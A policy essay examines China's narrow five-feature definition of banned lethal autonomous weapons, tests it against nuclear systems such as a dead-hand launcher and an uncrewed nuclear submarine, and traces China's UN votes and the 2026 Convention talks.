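Critics object that China defines autonomous weapons so narrowly that its proposed ban would cover almost nothing. Lawfare describes the 2018 definition as very narrow, with many exclusions.

Few armed forces would want a weapon that fits the definition. A machine that attacks regardless of its target may attack its owner's troops, and its owner could not turn it off. Using it would also break the rule of distinction, so a competent weapons review should reject it even without a new treaty.

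A designer could also escape the ban by removing one feature. Suppose a swarm of drones finds and kills people in a city without human involvement and keeps learning as it goes. If its operators can recall it, it lacks the third feature and is not "unacceptable", even if nobody is watching closely enough to recall it in time.

Two of the features, lethality and "evolution", are hard to test. Canada feared that a focus on lethality could allow non-lethal autonomous weapons. SIPRI argues that lethality depends more on how people use a weapon and what effects it has than on its design. Evolution depends on what humans expected, so a developer could always claim to have expected whatever the weapon learned to do. China seems to know that its criteria are unfinished, since it encourages "more specific evaluation criteria" for both autonomy and evolution.

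China replies that negotiators need an agreed and limited subject. The technology also has civilian uses, and China argues that widening the discussion would increase disagreement among governments and make them less likely to achieve anything. It adds that the Convention was never meant to ban all conventional weapons, and that a general prohibition could weaken countries' legitimate defences and their right to use the technology peacefully.

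China's model for the ban is the protocol on blinding lasers. The protocol is a fair precedent for a narrow ban because it prohibits only lasers specifically designed to blind people permanently, and still allows range-finders and other military lasers. But militaries could see a use for blinding lasers, and it is much less clear that the five-feature ban would prohibit anything they would want to use.

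China is also right that no single feature can be enough for a ban, since a ban based on lethality alone would cover rifles. The five features can be present or absent in 32 combinations. China's rule bans only the one with all five, while a rule that banned weapons with any of the features would cover 31. A treaty could fall between the two by banning any weapon that is lethal and autonomous and has at least one of the other three features, which would cover seven combinations.

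In July 2022 seven European countries, including France and Germany, suggested a simpler test. They would outlaw lethal weapons that operate completely outside human control and a responsible chain of command, and regulate the rest. Like the Chinese proposal, this has two parts and would not ban any weapon over which humans keep some control. But it would not exempt a weapon just because its software had stopped learning. The need to limit what a treaty covers justifies a narrow ban, but it doesn't explain why the ban should be as narrow as China's when the European one is already fairly narrow.

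### Three nuclear cases

The five features contain no exception for nuclear weapons, so they can be applied to nuclear systems, leaving aside the Convention's limits for now.

| Feature | AI that classifies warning data | System that launches when the leadership is dead | Uncrewed nuclear-armed submarine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lethality | No, it has no payload | Yes | Yes |
| Autonomy | No, if people decide how to respond | Yes, if no crew has to act | Only if it can fire without an order |
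| Impossibility for termination | No | Arguable | Arguable |
| Indiscriminate killing | No | Probably not | Probably not |
| Evolution | Possible | Not if its software is fixed | Possible |
| Banned? | No | No | No |

The warning program is the clearest example of a system China would not ban. China wants the talks to concentrate on "autonomous weapons platforms with a lethal mission payload", and a program that sorts infrared signals has no such payload. China also argues that autonomy outside the "killing chain" raises no humanitarian concern, and gives reconnaissance drones as an example.

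That argument fits poorly with the rest of the paper. Two paragraphs later, China lists the links of the killing chain as observation, orientation, decision and action, which are the steps of Boyd's OODA loop. Detecting a missile is observation, and working out what it is and where it is heading is orientation, so the warning program belongs to the killing chain by China's own list. The ban still would not cover it. Even if a lawyer treated the program and the missiles as one lethal weapon, a leader who still had to order the launch would be intervening in the process.

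A system that launches when the leadership is dead comes closest to what people imagine such a ban would cover. It is certainly lethal, but whether it is autonomous depends on when the "entire process" begins. The natural reading is that it begins when the system, already switched on by people, starts checking whether the leaders are alive. If officers in a bunker had to turn a key before a launch, the system would not be autonomous in China's sense.

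Whether anyone can terminate the system also depends on the starting point. The leaders could switch it off in peacetime, but perhaps nobody could once they were dead.

A dead hand would fall outside the ban because it lacks the last two features. It does not kill "regardless of conditions, scenarios and targets", because planners choose the conditions that trigger it and the targets it hits. China defines this feature by how the machine behaves, not by how many people it kills, so a dead hand would lack it even if its warheads killed a million civilians, which most people would call indiscriminate. It also would not evolve, because any careful engineer would freeze the software of a machine that can start a nuclear war, and that alone would be enough to keep it legal.

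Still, China could not easily call the dead hand acceptable. Under the 2022 paper, an acceptable weapon is "always under human control", and people can suspend it at any time. A dead hand works only when its controllers are gone. It therefore fits neither of the two categories China proposes for autonomous weapons. Chinese diplomats could reply that a weapon that fails the test for acceptable ones should not exist, and the Lima promise would support that argument. But the paper does not ban weapons for failing that test, and China lets each country choose its own measures for weapons outside the unacceptable group.

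Russia has developed a nuclear-armed underwater drone called Poseidon, so an uncrewed submarine is plausible. Radio waves penetrate seawater poorly, so a submarine that has to hide may be out of contact for long periods. Its designers would have two main choices. They could make it wait for an order before firing, in which case a human would control the most important step and the weapon would not meet China's test for autonomy. Or they could make it a sea-based dead hand, which would fire by itself if it heard nothing for a certain time.

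The second design is lethal and autonomous, and perhaps impossible to stop once it has dived. It would still have preselected targets and preset conditions. It might use learning software to avoid obstacles and pursuers, but that would count as evolution only if the software went beyond what its makers expected. So the ban would not cover this design either. The first design might qualify as acceptable if China read "at any time" loosely. On a literal reading, a submarine that people could not reach would not qualify, because they could not suspend it.

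The looser rule suggested above, which requires lethality, autonomy and any one of the remaining features, would probably ban both the fully automatic dead hand and the submarine that fires by itself. It would still not cover the warning program, because that is not a weapon. China's insistence on all five features therefore makes a large difference for machines that can launch but none for the software that informs a launch decision. Jiang's suggestion of gradually banning nuclear weapons on unmanned platforms would be a simpler way to deal with the submarine, since nobody would have to examine its software.

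### Why the Convention may exclude all three

Even a much wider definition might not cover a nuclear system, because China wants to put the definition in the Convention. Article 8 provides for new protocols on "other categories of conventional weapons". The Convention does not define "conventional", but diplomats normally use the word for weapons that are not nuclear, chemical or biological. That usage would exclude the dead hand and the submarine, because their warheads are nuclear, and the warning program, because it is neither a weapon nor part of a conventional one.

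China appears to share this view of the Convention. In a working paper, China (2025) calls it "an important legal instrument in the field of conventional arms control" and says its purpose is to deal with the indiscriminate use of conventional weapons. The 2022 paper does not mention nuclear weapons.

The parties can arguably agree on anything by consensus, including a protocol that covers every autonomous weapon, whatever its warhead. But all five recognized nuclear-weapon states are parties, and any one of them could block such a protocol.

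Despite the exclusion, a future protocol may have some effect on nuclear systems. If it required human control over the conventional version of China's DF-26, engineers would probably build the same controls into the nuclear version, since the missile and much of its software are the same. But a country could also take a missile outside the protocol by replacing its conventional warhead with a nuclear one.

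This limit applies equally to the European proposal and is not of China's making, but China has chosen to rely on this forum. In October 2025 the Chinese Ministry of Foreign Affairs called the Convention the most appropriate place to discuss lethal autonomous weapons. China therefore supports a ban in a forum where it could hardly affect nuclear forces, but it abstained when the General Assembly took up nuclear command directly in Resolution 80/23.

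### China's votes in New York

The General Assembly has taken up autonomous weapons every year since 2023, on resolutions led by Austria. China abstained in each of the first three years:

| Year | Vote | For | Against | Abstaining | China |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | First Committee | 164 | 5 | 8 | Abstained |
| 2024 | General Assembly | 166 | 3 | 15 | Abstained |
| 2025 | General Assembly | 164 | 6 | 7 | Abstained |

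The Convention on Cluster Munitions' *First Committee Report 2023* (2023) gives the 2023 result, and the UN General Assembly's *Lethal autonomous weapons systems* (2024) gives the 2024 roll call. A further resolution won 163 votes in 2026, according to *163 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons* by Stop Killer Robots, an international campaign for a treaty. China's vote that year is unconfirmed.

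China has voted more consistently than the United States, which voted for the resolution in 2024 and against it in 2025. Here too, China has differed somewhat from Russia, which voted against the resolution in all three years.

The abstentions are a little odd, because China doesn't plainly oppose anything the resolutions call for. The 2024 text notes the UN Secretary-General's call for a treaty with both prohibitions and regulations, the structure China proposed in 2022. China may have abstained because of the forum. As Stop Killer Robots' *161 states vote against the machine at the UN General Assembly* (2024) explains, that resolution set up two days of consultations in New York, open to every UN member, and China prefers to keep the subject in Geneva.

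But this can't explain why China abstained in 2025. That year's resolution arranged no more meetings in New York, and it asked the Convention's parties to finish their draft elements of an instrument "with a view to future negotiations", according to the United Nations summary. Timing may be a better explanation. China's Foreign Ministry supports negotiating a binding instrument only "when the conditions are mature". If China wants to decide when that is, it has a reason not to endorse a text that points towards negotiations. This is an inference from the wording of the resolutions and of China's statement.

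### The 2026 talks and the review conference

Since 2024 the expert group on autonomous weapons has worked on a "rolling text", a draft that its Dutch chair revised after each round of talks. In September 2025 Brazil told the group, on behalf of 42 countries, that the draft was a sufficient basis for negotiations. A year later more than 70 countries took that view, according to *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026) by Automated Decision Research, a group that tracks governments' positions.

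The experts agreed on a text on 5 September 2026. Citizen Digital's *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026) reports that the text defines lethal autonomous weapons and that 128 countries accepted it. China's part in the drafting is not publicly clear, but under the consensus rule it must at least have chosen not to block the text. China called the definition "the key" to any practical control, so now that one is agreed, it has one less reason to say that conditions are not mature.

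The Convention's seventh review conference opened in Geneva on 16 November 2026. A clear majority supported a proposal to negotiate a binding protocol by 2028, but the text weakened during the week. *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) describes the changes made on the last night. At about two in the morning on 21 November, delegates were considering a mandate to "negotiate, by consensus, an instrument, including prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly objected to both "negotiate" and "prohibitions and restrictions". By half past three, the text had "elaborate" in place of "negotiate" and no longer included "prohibitions and restrictions".

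The expert group now has until the end of 2028 to develop an instrument. JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) reports that governments put off deciding whether it will be binding. The Swiss president of the conference, Julien Thöni, defended the outcome as a "significant step forward", while the International Committee of the Red Cross regretted the lack of a clear mandate to negotiate.

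Both Løvold and JURIST blame Russia and the United States, and neither describes what China did. China may have supported the majority, stayed quiet, or only been less conspicuous than the other two. The result suits most of China's stated preferences, because the work stays in the Convention, proceeds by consensus and leaves a binding treaty for later. It fits less well with the 2022 paper, because the phrase Russia had removed covered both of China's proposals, to prohibit some weapons and regulate others. Because Russia would not accept any negotiations, China did not have to reveal whether it would join a treaty that banned more than the weapons its five features describe.
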